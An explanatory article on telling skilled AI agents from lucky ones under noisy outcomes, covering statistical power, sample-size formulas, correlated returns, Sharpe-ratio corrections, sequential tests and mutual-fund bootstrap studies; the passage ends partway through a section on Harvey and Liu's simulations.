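# Telling skilled AI agents from lucky ones when outcomes are noisy

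## Why good decisions can turn out badly

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model (LLM), that takes actions towards a goal instead of only answering questions. Some agents trade shares, while others estimate the probability of news events, play poker or run simulated shops. Chance affects the results of all these tasks, so an agent can lose after a good decision or win after a bad one. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Jackson Wang, 2026) reports that thousands of agents now trade their users' money, and that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, rank models by the returns their agents make. Economists who study fund managers faced the same problem decades ago, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

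### A bet worth taking

Suppose an agent can pay $1 for a 55% chance of receiving $2. Winning nets it $1 and losing costs it $1, so on average it gains $0.55 − $0.45 = $0.10 per bet. At stakes it can afford, the agent should take this bet every time, even though it will lose 45% of the time.

Repeating the bet makes the agent more likely to be ahead, but only slowly. After 10 bets it is behind with probability 26% and exactly level with probability 23%, so it shows a profit only about half the time. After 100 bets it is still behind in 13.5% of cases. A rival that pays the same price for a 50% chance, on separate draws, gains nothing on average. Yet after 10 bets each, the rival has more money than the agent in 33% of cases and the same amount in another 17%. After 100 bets each, the rival still leads in 22% of cases, and an evaluator who ranked the two by their winnings would then put the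 worse one first.

None of this makes the bet a mistake, because decision quality depends on what the agent knew, or could have found out, about the odds and the stakes when it chose. Outcome quality depends on what happened afterwards. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, approvingly quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who wrote, "A decision is therefore a bet". They add that information which arrives only after a decision has no bearing on how good the decision was. Bad decisions can also turn out well. An agent that pays 1 for a 45% chance of 2 has decided badly, but it will make a profit 45% of the time. If a public record of past draws showed a 40% chance and the agent assumed 55% without looking, it decided badly even if it won.

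The distinction between a good decision and a good outcome is basic to decision analysis, a discipline that the Stanford engineer Ronald Howard named and helped to found, according to OR/MS Today's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026). The Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* adds that consistently better decisions lead to better outcomes on average. Because of that link, a track record is evidence of decision quality, though each outcome carries only a little information about the decision behind it.

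Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is a reasonable first sign of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew, especially if the decision maker has a motive to mislead. Outcomes also provide information about unknown odds. For example, you can learn about the share of red cards in a deck of unknown make-up by drawing from it, but you learn nothing new by drawing from an ordinary deck with replacement. Evaluators of AI agents often don't know the odds, so they can't simply ignore results. The error, which psychologists call outcome bias, is to give a result more weight than its information justifies. This bias does damage after wins as well as losses. Amstat News (2026) argues that good outcomes deserve the same audit as bad ones, because people are most likely to repeat a shaky process after it succeeds by luck.

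### Skill, luck and the usual tests

From here on, *skill* means the part of an agent's expected result that comes from its decisions, measured against a stated benchmark. If the benchmark is the 50% rival, which earns zero on average, the agent's skill is 0.10 per bet. *Luck* is the agent's actual result minus what its decisions would earn on average. Here it is +0.90 on each win and −1.10 on each loss, and it averages zero in the long run.

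The benchmark has to be stated because the measure of skill depends on it. If anyone could take the bet with a 52% chance of winning, the benchmark would earn 0.04 and the agent's skill would fall to 0.06. For a stock trader, the *benchmark return* is what a simple alternative, such as holding the whole market, would have earned over the same period. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies lost 18.6% in 2022, according to Jackson Wang's figures. A trader that lost 10% that year beat the benchmark, but not necessarily through skill.

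An evaluator doesn't know that the agent's true average gain is 0.10 and has to estimate it from a track record. Suppose the agent wins 55 of its 100 bets, for an average gain of 0.10. The *standard error* is the typical distance, due to chance alone, between such an estimate and the true value. Single results typically differ from their average by about 1, and averaging 100 of them reduces this tenfold, so the standard error is about 0.10. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives the *t-statistic*, which here is about 1. The usual threshold for a single test is about 2, so a record that exactly matches the agent's true skill falls well short. The agent would need 60 wins to pass.

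The threshold of 60 wins is based on the *null distribution*, the spread of results that agents without skill would produce. Over 100 bets, about 96% of fair-coin bettors finish with between 40 and 60 wins, and just under 3% reach 60 or more, so few unskilled agents pass. *Statistical power* is the chance that a test detects skill of a given size when it is there. For an agent with a true 55% chance of winning each bet, the power is only 18%. Most such agents would fail the test, so failing it doesn't prove that an agent lacks skill.

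There is no formula for what an unskilled agent would earn on real trades, but an evaluator can build a null distribution from the trading record. Jackson Wang replaced the stock in every trade the agents made with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times to see what picking at random would have earned.

### Where the variation comes from

So far, the coin has been the only source of luck. An LLM agent's results vary for two further reasons, which need different remedies.

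Outcomes depend partly on randomness in the world, such as the next card, a surprise in a company's earnings, or how many customers turn up on a Tuesday. The agent adds randomness of its own. Language models normally pick their words by random draws, so the same model with the same information may buy in one run and hold in the next. On the multiple-choice questions about algorithmic trading in *Backtrader-Bench* (2026), the model Opus 4.6 scored 76.7% in one run and averaged 64.3% over ten. A *seed* is the number that fixes the random draws in one run, so that an evaluator can repeat the run or vary it. In Jackson Wang's replays of past markets, when two runs of one model over the same period differed only in the seed, their returns differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. The best and worst models of the 2026 period were only 8.7 points apart.

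The evaluator's choice of years, tasks or questions also adds noise. Sida Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) illustrates this with a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another 52. Even if each model gave the same answers on every rerun, the gap would mean little, because a fresh set of 100 equally suitable questions would typically move either score by about 5. Wang calls this variation "data noise" and the variation from a model's random sampling of answers "prediction noise", and shows that the total variance is the sum of the variances from each.

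Running the agent many times on the same past days averages out only the randomness in its own choices, because the history is the same in every run. Suppose the agent now takes each 55% bet only half the time, at random. Over 100 fresh bets, it should gain 5 on average. Suppose an evaluator then tests it on 100 past bets of which only 48 happened to win; about one stretch in ten is that unlucky or worse. A single run on this history might end anywhere from roughly −12 to +8. A thousand runs would average −2, give or take 0.2, so the evaluator would have a very precise estimate with the wrong sign.

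Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, gives a way to express how much of the variation reruns leave untouched. The work concerns agents in training whose tools fail at random, and it splits the variance of an agent's reward into the part that the environment's draws explain, σ²(env), and the rest, σ²(pol). The *luck share* is then

λ = σ²(env) / (σ²(env) + σ²(pol)).

The luck share is 1 for the agent that always bets, since only the coin varies, and almost exactly one half for the wavering agent. Sakib warns against reading the remainder as pure skill, because σ²(pol) also includes the interaction between chance events and the agent's choices. The same tool failure may ruin one attempt but not another, depending on what the agent does next.

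Rerunning an agent in one simulated world is a different test from moving it to another. In *Business Arena*, Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) had 15 models each run a cross-border online shop ten times in the same simulated market. Differences between models explained 64.8% of the variation in final wealth. The other 35.2% was between repeated runs of the same model, where small early differences in stock and cash had compounded. Averaging each model's ten runs raised the reliability of the scores (the share of their variance that reflects lasting differences between models) from 0.63 for a single run to 0.94. But Pan and colleagues limit that figure to the one market all the models shared, and say that only tests in other markets could show whether the ranking holds elsewhere.

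In *KiranaBench* (Churiwal, Arora and colleagues, 2026), each seed sets the opening stock and cash, the customers and the suppliers of an Indian neighbourhood shop, so it amounts to a different month of trade. Over three seeds, the model Gemma 4's results ranged from a profit of 37,226 rupees to a loss of 40,762, while the best model's average profit was 13,683. Gemma had only one run per month, so some of that spread may come from its own sampling, but the effect of the month clearly cannot be ignored. The meaning of "averaged over several seeds" in a report on an agent therefore depends on what the seeds changed, which is worth checking.

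### Which tasks have the problem

Market returns are very noisy because many traders compete away the easy gains, and what remains is small next to the daily swings in price. Forecasting is noisy because an event either happens or does not, so a forecaster who gave 80% to something that failed to occur may have been exactly right about the odds. Business results are noisy too. In *Business Arena*, the model with the highest average, Gemini 3.1 Pro, turned $80,000 into a mean of $188,488 but still finished one run in ten below its starting capital. Card games are easier to repeat, but few evaluators run enough of them. In *Cattle Trade* (2026), a game of bluffing, bidding and bargaining between LLMs, Sonnet 4.5 had an unusually wide error band around its rating because it had played only 14 games.

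Someone can check a mathematical proof or a computer program directly, but even a perfect record of a trade's result doesn't show whether the trade was a good decision. Scores on proofs and programs still vary between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on 500 real software issues, using automated tests to decide whether each repair worked. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent, and scores varied even at the setting meant to remove random sampling from the model's answers. But this variation comes mostly from the agent. More runs average it out, and the tests check what each repaired program does.

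An evaluator can separate skill from luck in two ways. The first is to collect more outcomes until the luck averages out, using new time periods and not just new runs over the same one. This doesn't require a theory of what a good decision looks like, but it takes time, and the agent or the market may have changed before the record is long enough. The second is to score the decisions themselves. If an agent stakes 1 on a 55% chance of getting back 2, an evaluator who knows those odds can credit it with an expected profit of 0.10 before the outcome is known. Many of the odds in poker can be calculated from the rules and the cards, but nobody knows the odds in a market, so the evaluator has to find a substitute, such as what a random trade on the same day would have earned.

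## How many outcomes a fair judgement needs

After 100 bets, the agent with a 55% chance of winning each one still fails the usual test more often than it passes. A longer record would help, and an evaluator can calculate the length needed in advance.

### The sample-size formula

Let δ be the edge, or skill per bet, that the evaluator wants to detect, and let σ be the standard deviation of a single result. The average of n independent results then has a standard error of σ/√n. An evaluator who accepts a 5% risk of passing an unskilled agent by chance sets the threshold 1.645 standard errors above the benchmark. This is a one-sided test, which checks only whether the agent beats the benchmark. The more familiar threshold of about 2 standard errors is for a two-sided test, which also flags unusually bad records.

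A skilled agent's average scatters around δ by the same standard error. For it to clear the threshold 80% of the time, δ has to lie another 0.842 standard errors above the threshold. So δ = (1.645 + 0.842) × σ/√n, and solving for n gives

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × σ/δ)² ≈ 6.18 × (σ/δ)².

For the coin, the outcome of each bet has a standard deviation of about 0.5 and the edge is 0.05, so n is about 620 independent bets. Because n is inversely proportional to the square of the edge, an agent with half the edge, a win rate of 52.5%, needs four times as many bets, about 2,470. If the evaluator also has to estimate the rival's win rate from separate bets, the variances add, and each agent needs about 1,240 bets at the original edge of 0.05.

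Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the two-sided version for comparing two language models on the same questions. In his example, detecting a gap of three percentage points takes 969 questions. He also calculates that on a test of 198 questions, answering each question ten times instead of once shrinks the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, even unlimited reruns would only reduce it to about 6.6, because the choice of questions still adds noise. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes a function that returns the number of questions needed for 80% power.

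### Years for a trader

For a fund or a trading agent, analysts usually start from alpha, the average return that the market and broad styles of stock don't explain. The information ratio is yearly alpha divided by the yearly standard deviation of that unexplained return. This is δ/σ with the year as the unit, so the formula gives the number of years needed as 6.18 divided by the square of the ratio. *Notes on the Sharpe ratio* (Pav, 2021) gives almost the same constant, 6.20.

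| Information ratio | Years for an 80% chance of detection | Chance of passing after 1 year | Chance of passing after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99 | 8% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 13% | 22% |
| 1 | 6 | 26% | 53% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 64% | 97% |

An agent with no skill passes 5% of the time, so a one-year record barely distinguishes it from an agent with a ratio of 0.5.

The expected t-statistic is the ratio times the square root of the number of years, so at a ratio of 0.5 it reaches 2 after 16 years. A test at that point misses half of all agents with exactly this much skill, because the t-statistic an evaluator computes varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of about 1 and falls below 2 half the time. An 80% chance of exceeding 2 requires an expected value of 2.84, which takes 32 years. The table's figure of 25 years is shorter only because it uses a lower, one-sided threshold.

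*Why No One Can Tell Who's Winning* simulated ten-year records for 100 portfolio managers, with ten programmed to outperform and ten to underperform, and concluded that the standard tests could not detect the level of skill real managers can hope for. The formula gives a similar result. At a ratio of 0.5, a ten-year record passes the one-sided test 47% of the time.

### Hands of poker

Poker players measure their winnings in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand) per 100 hands. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues estimate in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) that a strong professional wins about 5. They also report that their poker program beat Slumbot, an earlier champion program, by 19.4 ± 4.1 over 150,000 hands of the two-player game with no limit on bets. If the 4.1 is one standard error, the standard deviation over 100 hands is 4.1 × √1,500, or about 159. The professional's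 edge is about a thirtieth of that, so detecting it takes about 625,000 hands. Detecting an edge of 19.4 takes about 41,000 hands.

The answer depends on how one reads the margin. If 4.1 is half the width of a 95% interval, the standard deviation is nearer 81 and the professional needs about 160,000 hands. An earlier match supports the higher figure. In 2015 the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100, which *AIVAT* (2016) describes as only on the edge of statistical significance. That implies a standard deviation of roughly 130, in which case the professional would need about 420,000 hands. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), the organisers of a later match between the program Libratus and four leading players raised the number of hands to 120,000 and got a significant result.

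Having GPT-5.4 play 5,000 hands at its highest reasoning setting cost Provost and colleagues $1,915 and took 636 hours of running time. At that rate, 625,000 hands would cost about $240,000 and take nine years if the model played them one after another. The researchers could use only 5,000 because the models were losing heavily and because they subtracted the part of the luck that can be calculated from the cards, which by their figures cuts the number of hands needed tenfold.

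People in the legal debate over whether poker is gambling cite a much lower number. In *Beyond Chance?*, Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015) analysed 456 million player-hands from an online poker site and found by simulation that skill outweighs chance after about 1,500 hands. That figure describes a whole population, which includes many very weak players and has differences between players far larger than 5 big blinds, so it doesn't mean that 1,500 hands are enough to judge one good player. In the same data, they ranked everyone who had played at least 1,000 hands in six months. The top tenth had won 32.7 big blinds per 100 hands. Those of them who kept playing won 5.1 over the next six months, while the bottom tenth went from −36.1 to −5.9 (all four averages give more weight to players with more hands). The top group still did better, but the gap shrank by about five-sixths.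 Changes in who kept playing may explain part of that. Most players' first ranking was based on fewer than 2,300 hands, so much of the original gap was probably luck.

### When outcomes move together

All these numbers assume independent outcomes. An agent that buys 20 technology shares on a Monday has made something closer to one bet than to 20, because a bad day for the sector hurts all of them. If every pair of outcomes has the same correlation ρ, the variance of their sum contains n(n − 1) shared terms on top of the n separate ones, and the record is worth only

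n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent outcomes. Statisticians call this the effective sample size. With a correlation of 0.1, which sounds harmless, 100 trades are worth about 9, and 1,000 trades are worth 9.9. However many the agent makes, the total never passes 1/ρ, which is 10.

When bets within a day are correlated, the agent can still build up enough evidence by trading on more days. Suppose it places 20 bets a day, with a correlation of 0.1 within the day and none between days. Each day then provides as much evidence as 20/2.9, or about 7, independent bets. To match 620 independent bets, the agent has to trade for 90 days and place about 1,800 bets.

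The same arithmetic applies to written tests. Miller measured the effect of grouped questions on DROP, a reading test whose 9,622 questions concern only 588 passages. Accounting for the grouping roughly tripled the standard error, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. In MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems that each appear in ten languages, the standard error rose by a factor of 1.88, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem.

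Returns can also be correlated from one period to the next, as when a fund values rarely traded assets at stale prices. According to Pav, a correlation of ν between consecutive returns widens the spread of the usual t-statistic by a factor of √((1 + ν)/(1 − ν)). At ν = 0.2 the factor is 1.22, and the 25-year wait becomes 37 years. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, found that correlation between monthly returns can cause a hedge fund's yearly Sharpe ratio to be overstated by as much as 65%, enough to change the ranking of funds substantially.

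### Lopsided returns

The ratio in Lo's title is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of returns. Investors use it more widely than the information ratio, and the same waiting times apply to it. His standard error for an estimated Sharpe ratio, when returns follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, is

√((1 + SR²/2) / n),

where SR is the ratio per period and n the number of periods. The extra SR²/2 reflects the fact that the evaluator has to estimate the standard deviation as well as the average. It hardly matters for modest skill: a yearly ratio of 0.5 is 0.144 per month, and the term adds about 1% to the variance.

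The shape of the returns can matter much more. López de Prado (2017), in *The Sharp Razor*, takes a fund with 24 months of returns that average 3.6% a month with a standard deviation of 7.9%. Its monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.458, or 1.59 a year, which looks excellent. But its skewness, a measure of lopsidedness, is −2.4, so its large surprises are mostly losses. Its kurtosis, which measures how often extreme returns occur, is 10.2, against 3 for a normal distribution. With skewness γ₃ and kurtosis γ₄, the 1 + SR²/2 in Lo's formula becomes

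V = 1 − γ₃ × SR + ((γ₄ − 1)/4) × SR².

For this fund V is 2.60, where normal returns would give 1.10. The larger V raises the standard error from 0.22 to 0.34, using n − 1 as the divisor, which Pav notes is more accurate for short records. The estimated probability that the fund's true ratio exceeds zero falls from 98% to 91%, below the usual 95% threshold.

Bailey and López de Prado turned this round in 2012 to ask how long the record would have to be. Their minimum track record length is

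1 + V × (1.645 / (SR − SR\*))²,

where SR\* is the ratio the fund has to beat. With SR\* at zero, the fund would need 15 months if its returns were normal, and needs 35 with the returns it has.

This length is how long a record must be for a ratio *already observed* to count as significant, which differs from a sample size in the earlier sense. For an observed yearly ratio of 0.5, it is 10.8 years, compared with 25 in the table. If an agent's true ratio is 0.5, an evaluator who plans a 10.8-year test has only an even chance of seeing a ratio that high. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) lists neglecting statistical power among five common errors in the use of Sharpe ratios.

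They also give an approximation for returns that are both lopsided and correlated over time. According to skills.sh's *Sharpe Ratio Non-IID Corrections*, which transcribes the formulas for use by coding agents, the new formula for minimum length uses the value of V at the threshold instead of at the observed ratio. When the threshold is zero, skewness and kurtosis drop out. With a correlation of 0.2 between consecutive months, the example fund needs only 19.5 months, so its 24-month record is long enough, though it was too short under the older formula. But such a record has only 59% power to detect a true monthly ratio of 0.5.

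No version of the formula can account for losses that have not happened yet. An agent that wins $1 with probability 99% and loses $99 otherwise gains zero on average, but it has a 61% chance of a perfect record after 50 bets. With such a record, the measured standard deviation is zero, the Sharpe ratio is infinite, and the measured skewness does not reveal the risk. An evaluator can find the danger only by looking at the bets themselves. Clusters of turbulent days also cause problems. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual error formulas hold only if averages of squared returns converge at the normal rate as the record grows, which is not guaranteed when extreme returns are common.

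### Checking the record as it grows

So far we have assumed that the evaluator fixes the length of the record in advance and tests once. People who run an agent rarely do that. They look at the account every week and are inclined to stop when the result seems clear.

Testing repeatedly as outcomes arrive makes a false verdict more likely. If an agent has no skill, a single two-sided test with a 5% error rate has a 5% chance of giving a false verdict. If the evaluator instead tests at five equally spaced moments and stops at the first significant result, the chance is 14%. It rises to 19% with ten tests and 25% with twenty. With no limit on the number of tests, a false verdict is eventually certain.

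One remedy is to plan the checks in advance and raise the threshold for passing. With five checks, requiring a t-statistic of 2.41 at each keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Maintaining 80% power increases the maximum number of outcomes needed by about 23%, but a skilled agent will often pass early.

A sequential test lets the evaluator check the record after every bet. For the coin, it compares how probable the record is under a 55% win rate with how probable it is under 50%. The evaluator starts at 1, then multiplies by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1 after each win and by 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 after each loss. The evaluator declares skill if the product reaches 16, declares no skill if it falls to 0.21, and otherwise continues. These limits come from the error rates, since 16 is 80% divided by 5% and 0.21 is 20% divided by 95%. They keep the two risks of error close to 5% and 20%, despite the constant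 checking.

Early verdicts rightly require strong evidence. After 100 bets, the agent would need 67 wins to be judged skilled. The test still needs fewer bets on average than the fixed test's 620. It takes about 380 if the agent has the 55% win rate and 270 if it has no edge. An individual record can run much longer than the average, and some of the saving is lost if the evaluator guesses the edge badly.

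An evaluator who sets no limit on the wait can use a simpler rule with only one boundary, declaring skill when the running product reaches 20. The product equals the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets a tenth of their current money, at even odds, that the next outcome will be a win. Against a fair coin, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching $20, so the rule has at most a 5% chance of declaring an agent with no skill to be skilled. The 55% agent takes about 600 bets on average to reach the boundary.

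### When trading more often helps

An agent that makes one independent bet a week needs about 12 years to reach 620 bets, while an agent that makes ten a day needs 62 days. Frequent decisions therefore offer the best chance of judging an AI agent within a reasonable time, provided that each one is an independent bet with the same edge.

Measuring the same bets more often barely shortens the record needed. For an observed yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.5, López de Prado gives a minimum record of 11.02 years with monthly returns, 10.87 with weekly and 10.83 with daily. Monthly measurement gives 12 times as many observations as yearly measurement, but it divides the average return by 12 and the standard deviation by only √12, so the Sharpe ratio per observation falls enough to offset almost all of the gain.

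It doesn't help much if an agent reconsiders the same holding every hour, or places 500 trades a day that all depend on one view of interest rates, because the number of separate ideas matters more than the number of orders. Faster trading can also reduce the average edge per trade, since every trade incurs a fee and there may not be ten good opportunities a day. If an agent trades ten times as often for a third of the edge per trade, the evaluator needs nine times as many trades to distinguish its skill from luck, which takes about as long as before.

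### When the model changes first

A human fund manager might stay in the job for 25 years, but language models are replaced much sooner. Provost and colleagues, for example, tested GPT-5.3 and its successor GPT-5.4 in the same study. An evaluator whose record of an agent spans such a change has to ask how much of the old version's skill the new one shares.

In their results, GPT-5.3 lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands at the highest reasoning setting and GPT-5.4 lost 17.8. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 lost 22.3 and 20.4, and Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro lost 30.1 and 30.8. Neighbouring versions scored similarly, but the difference between the two Opus models has a standard error of about 13, so their skill could have changed a lot in either direction. Skill clearly did change over longer spans, with losses falling from 136.2 for GPT-4 to 16 for GPT-5.3 in less than three years. Models that share a version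 number can also perform very differently, since the small GPT-5.4 Mini, run without reasoning, lost 107.9.

When a developer swaps an agent's model, the old version's record gives limited evidence about the new version's skill, however long the record is. In the coin example, results have a standard deviation of 1 per bet. Suppose a swap typically shifts the agent's skill by 0.05 per bet, up or down. The old version's average over n bets then estimates the new version's skill with a variance of 1/n + 0.05². A record of 600 old bets is therefore as informative as 240 new ones, and even an endless record is no more informative than 400 new ones. The size of the typical shift is also uncertain, and an evaluator can learn it only by following several swaps.

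Running both versions side by side is usually quicker than starting again. If they face the same bets and their results have a correlation of 0.9, subtracting one version's results from the other's cancels most of the luck. Detecting a difference of 0.10 per bet then takes about 125 shared bets, compared with 1,240 for each version if they bet separately. This comparison shows only whether the new version is better or worse than the old one. If nobody had established that the old version was skilled, a close match doesn't show whether either version is.

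## What mutual-fund records show about whether anyone is skilled

It can take 25 years to detect one trader's skill. Economists who study mutual funds (portfolios that a manager picks on behalf of many investors) face the same wait with each fund, but they have records from thousands of funds. They can therefore test whether the group has more very good and very bad results than luck alone would produce, which is easier than determining whether a particular manager is skilled.

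### Beating the market without alpha

To look for skill, economists first have to subtract the returns anyone could have earned by taking the same risks. In 1968 Michael Jensen fitted a straight line for each fund relating its returns to the market's, with both measured above the return on a safe asset. The line's slope is the fund's beta, and its height where the market earns the same as the safe asset is the fund's alpha.

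Eugene Fama and Kenneth French added two more factors in 1993, and Mark Carhart added another in 1997. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017), in *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance*, use the resulting four-factor regression:

R − r = α + β(M − r) + s × SMB + h × HML + m × MOM + ε

R is the fund's return in a given month, M the market's and r the safe asset's. SMB is the return on small companies' shares minus that on large ones. HML is the return on shares that are cheap relative to the company's accounting value minus that on expensive ones. MOM, for momentum, is the return on shares that have recently done well minus that on those that have done badly. The coefficients β, s, h and m are the fund's factor exposures, and ε is the part of that month's return that the other terms don't explain.

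*Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) reports that from 1984 to 2006 the market earned 0.64% a month more than US Treasury bills, and recent winners earned 0.79% a month more than recent losers. Suppose a fund had a beta of 1.1, a momentum exposure of 0.25 and no exposure to the other two factors. Those exposures would have earned 1.1 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.79 = 0.90% a month above bills. A fund that earned exactly that would have beaten the market by 0.26% a month, or about 3% a year, with an alpha of zero. A mechanical rule could have produced the same return before trading costs. Jensen's regression omits momentum, so the fund's alpha in that regression would have been about 0.20% a month, assuming that momentum and market returns are uncorrelated.

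Buying recent winners may have been a good decision, but this benchmark gives a manager no credit for it, even one who exploited momentum before economists had described it. Fama and French take no position on why the factors earned returns; they treat them as passive alternatives against which to measure a manager. The choice of factors greatly affects the results. When Fama and French used the market as the only factor, they found what looked like strong evidence that some managers more than covered their costs, but most of it disappeared when they added size and value.

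They also pooled all the actively managed funds in their sample, weighted by size. The pool had an alpha of 0.13% a year with three factors and −0.05% with four, before subtracting the costs in funds' expense ratios, which include management fees. Neither figure was distinguishable from zero. After those costs, the alphas were −0.81% and −1.00%. So investors got nothing in return for the fees on the average dollar. But some managers may still have been skilled, with their gains offset by other managers' losses.

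### Simulating funds without skill

Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2005) introduced a way to tell these possibilities apart in *Can Mutual Fund “Stars” Really Pick Stocks?*, a working paper that the Journal of Finance published the next year. They used a bootstrap, which reshuffles the observed data to show how much results vary by chance. With small variations, the procedure is as follows.

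1. Run the factor regression on each fund and record its alpha and t-statistic.
2. Subtract each fund's alpha from all its monthly returns. If a fund with an alpha of 0.2% a month earned 1.5% in March, its adjusted return for March is 1.3%. The ups and downs stay the same, but the fund's alpha is now exactly zero.
3. Draw months at random from the record, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new history is as long as the old. Some months will appear three times and others not at all.
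4. Run the regression again on the new history. Most alphas will no longer be zero, because some funds drew more of their good months than others, but these alphas are entirely luck.
5. Repeat this thousands of times and compare the simulated t-statistics with the real ones.

Fama and French compared real and simulated funds at the same rank. Before expenses, and using a three-factor model, the real fund at the 95th percentile had a t-statistic of 2.04. The simulated funds at that rank averaged 1.68, and 92% of the simulation runs gave a value below 2.04. The best funds therefore did somewhat better than they usually would by luck alone.

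Researchers rank funds by t-statistic because a fund with a short life or a risky strategy can easily show a huge alpha by chance. They simulate because the textbook formulas assume normally distributed errors, which Kosowski and colleagues rejected for 48% of their funds. Drawing single months destroys any link between one month and the next. Kosowski and colleagues therefore also tried drawing blocks of up to ten months, and Blake and colleagues report that the results barely changed.

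A procedure that erases every fund's alpha can still reveal skill. The economist John Cochrane's *Fama and French Mutual Funds notes* illustrate this with two imaginary managers, one who earns 5% every period and one who loses 5% every period. Subtracting each manager's average leaves only zeros to reshuffle, so every simulated alpha is zero. The real alphas are +5% and −5%, and luck can't explain the gap because neither manager's results vary.

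With real funds, a record's variation over time shows how far luck could have moved its average. If luck is independent of skill, their variances add:

variance of estimated alphas = variance of true alphas + σ²/T,

where σ is the standard deviation of a fund's unexplained return and T is the length of its record. The simulation supplies the last term. Cochrane applied the same subtraction to t-statistics from a version of Fama and French's tables. The simulated ones had a standard deviation of 1.18 and the real ones 1.32, which leaves about 0.60 for true differences between funds, since 0.60² + 1.18² ≈ 1.32². By this estimate, luck accounted for about 80% of the variance.

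The subtraction doesn't show which funds are skilled or how many there are. The real t-statistics averaged −0.53. If true skill follows a normal curve around that average, about a fifth of funds have a true alpha above zero. But a group of unusually bad funds would widen the spread as much as a group of good ones, so that estimate depends heavily on the assumed curve.

### Two answers from similar records

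Kosowski and colleagues studied 1,788 US share funds that had at least 60 months of returns between 1975 and 2002. After costs, 29 funds had an estimated alpha above 10% a year, compared with nine expected from luck in the simulation. About half of the funds with an estimated alpha above 7% a year had skilled managers, and the rest were lucky. The researchers concluded that a sizeable minority of managers picked stocks well enough to more than cover their costs, although skilled managers became rarer after 1990.

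When performance was estimated before costs, from the shares that funds held, the top funds did slightly better than they did after costs, while the worst funds' results were not significantly different from zero. This suggests that bad funds were mostly expensive rather than bad at choosing shares.

Fama and French studied 3,156 funds from 1984 to 2006 and found much less evidence of skill. With four factors and returns after costs, the real t-statistics were below the simulated averages at every percentile they reported. Funds around the 90th percentile beat their three-factor benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year over their time in the sample, yet about 90% of the simulation runs produced a better result at that rank. They estimated that the top 3% of funds had a true alpha after costs of about zero with three factors and below zero with four. They suspect that this group includes some skilled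 managers, but that lucky managers with negative true alphas offset them.

Before expenses, they did find signs of skill, both positive and negative. To estimate how much skill varied, they gave each simulated fund a true alpha drawn at random from a normal curve centred on zero, and adjusted the curve's width until the simulation matched the real records. A standard deviation of about 1.25% a year fitted best. With that spread, about one fund in six has a true alpha above 1.25% a year before expenses, and about one in 40 has more than 2.5%. The standard error of a single fund's estimated alpha averaged 3.4% a year, nearly three times the spread in true alpha. If a fund with that standard error has an estimated alpha of 5% a year, the best estimate of its true alpha is therefore only about 0.6%.

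Both teams ran bootstraps on US share funds but reached different conclusions. The main technical difference is that Kosowski and colleagues drew months separately for each fund, while Fama and French drew one set of months for all funds. Suppose 200 funds own the same oil shares, whose movements the four factors don't capture. After a good decade for oil, all 200 show a positive alpha. When every fund gets the same months, a run that happens to include many good months for oil raises all 200 alphas together. The 95th percentile therefore varies widely from run to run, and a high value in the real data is unsurprising. When each fund gets its own months, some oil funds draw good months and others draw bad ones, so the effects cancel out. Every run then gives nearly the same 95th percentile, and the real value looks exceptional.

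The teams also differed in which funds they included. Fama and French accepted funds with as few as eight months of returns, and argued that the 60-month minimum favours survivors. To see how much each choice mattered, they reran the comparison for 1975 to 2002 using their own method of drawing months. The results below are for four-factor t-statistics after costs.

| Months drawn | Minimum record | Period | Runs in which the simulated 95th percentile was below the real one |
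|---|---|---|---|
| Separately for each fund | 60 months | 1975–2002 | over 99% |
| Together for all funds | 60 months | 1975–2002 | 82% |
| Together for all funds | 8 months | 1975–2002 | 68% |
| Together for all funds | 8 months | 1984–2006 | 24% |

Drawing the months together is enough to reduce overwhelming evidence to a result that would fail the usual 95% threshold. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from the period studied, and later data support that reading. According to Alpha Architect's *Can mutual fund stars still pick stocks?*, Timothy Riley repeated Kosowski and colleagues' analysis and got similar results for 1975 to 2002, but found no sign that funds picked stocks well enough to more than cover their costs from 2003 to 2017.

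Blake and colleagues tried both ways of drawing months on 561 British share funds from 1998 to 2008. The average manager failed to beat the benchmark after fees under either method. Before fees, 95% of managers did no better than luck when months were drawn separately for each fund, and no manager beat luck when all funds shared the same months.

### Planting skill to test the tests

Real records can't show which test is right, because nobody knows which managers were skilled. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, therefore created records in which they knew which funds were skilled. They took real returns, set every fund's alpha to zero and then gave a randomly chosen share of funds a true alpha. Next they drew the same months for every fund to create one possible history, and deleted some returns so that as many funds had short records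 as in the real data. They ran the competing tests on the result and repeated the process many times.

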